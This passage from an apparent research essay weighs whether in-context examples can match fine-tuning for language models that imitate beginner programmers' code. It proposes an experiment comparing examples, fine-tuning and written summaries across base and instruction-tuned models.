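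Even if a good prompt exists, it may be hard to find. Yu and colleagues prove that finding the best text prompt of limited length is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case efficiently. *Why is prompting hard?* (2025) adds that viewing a prompt as evidence doesn't by itself predict which prompt will be best. But NP-hardness concerns the worst cases, and a teacher needs only a good prompt. These results are a reason to keep trying after a few failed prompts, but they also support the weaker claim that some patterns are hard to elicit.

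### Patterns that nobody has described

The best argument for a limit on prompting is that people don't know how to describe many of their own habits. A teacher may know that beginners forget to handle empty lists, but not how often, or how that varies with how many spaces they leave out and how much code they change at a time. A fine-tuned model can learn such combinations from the data without anyone describing them.

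But a prompt can show a pattern through examples instead of describing it. If it includes ten submissions in which the same student never puts spaces around the equals sign, the model can continue the habit even if the prompt doesn't mention PEP 8. Any pattern in the fine-tuning data would also be present in a prompt that contained the same data. Researchers can also describe more than teachers can, because a computer can count missing spaces and report how often they occur, though GPT-4 followed such frequencies only loosely.

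Yin, He and colleagues (2024), in *Deeper Insights Without Updates*, found that models picked up unstated patterns in artificial tasks significantly better from examples in the prompt than from fine-tuning, even though fine-tuning used thousands of times more examples. The models had 0.5 to 7 billion weights. In some tasks, the answer depended on whether something was odd or even, and in others, parts of a calculation cancelled out.

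This is direct evidence against the idea that implicit patterns always require fine-tuning. However, the patterns Yin and colleagues used were exact rules. A few examples can reveal a rule, but estimating how often something happens takes many. Suppose students forget a boundary case in 30% of their programs. The standard error of an estimate is about 20 percentage points with five programs and still nearly 5 with 100. Five programs in a prompt therefore can't establish the right frequency by themselves, although a model that has already learned how beginners behave needs less information from the prompt.

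It is also unclear how far examples can override what a model has learned. Petrov and colleagues mention an earlier finding that examples in the prompt couldn't overcome skills from training. But when Bigelow and colleagues swapped the labels "positive", "neutral" and "negative" in a task about financial news, Llama's answers shifted towards the new labels much as they had shifted towards the personas. Imitating a student's misconception similarly requires the model to replace a familiar answer with a wrong one.

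Fine-tuned models have so far imitated student code better than prompted models, but they learned from thousands of submissions that the prompted models did not have.

### The experiment that would separate the claims

A fair test would use the same student submissions with the same base model, once as in-context examples and once as fine-tuning data. Both versions would then imitate the same new students, with the same exercise text and the same earlier attempts in the prompt. Researchers would repeat the test with different numbers of submissions, such as 5, 20, 100, 500 and 1,000. If a submission averages 100 tokens, the largest set would take about 100,000 tokens, which fits into the prompt of many current models.

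Testing several random selections of examples at each amount would show how much the results depend on which examples are chosen. The team should also test a written summary of the same submissions, including how often errors and style violations occur, to separate the effect of describing the submissions from the effect of showing them.

The measures would have to include the probability that each version gives to the students' real programs, which doesn't depend on the sampling settings. The models should also continue whole submission streams from their own output and be compared with a rule that resubmits the last attempt. Results for familiar and new exercises should be separate. Genewein and colleagues note that learning through weights sometimes generalises poorly, so examples in the prompt might do relatively better on new exercises.

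| Result | What it would support |
|---|---|
| The examples match fine-tuning at some amount | A prompt of practical length can elicit the pattern |
| The examples match it, but the written summary doesn't | The pattern is hard to describe but not impossible to prompt |
| The examples stop helping at a lower level, well before the prompt is full | This way of prompting has a practical limit for this model |
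| The examples are still helping when the prompt is full | The limit, if there is one, lies beyond the tested length |

The researchers would test the limit for groups by comparing one set of examples for the whole class with a different set for each simulated student. If only the different sets reproduced the spread of the real class, the limit would come from using a fixed prompt, not from prompting in general.

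Repeating the experiment with the instruction-tuned version of the same model would allow a comparison with the base model, which the main studies of student code lack. If the tuned version needed more examples but eventually did as well as the base model, post-training would only have lowered the probability that the model initially gives to the author being a novice. If its performance levelled off below the base model's, post-training would probably have changed what the model can imitate, and more examples of the same kind would not restore the lost ability.
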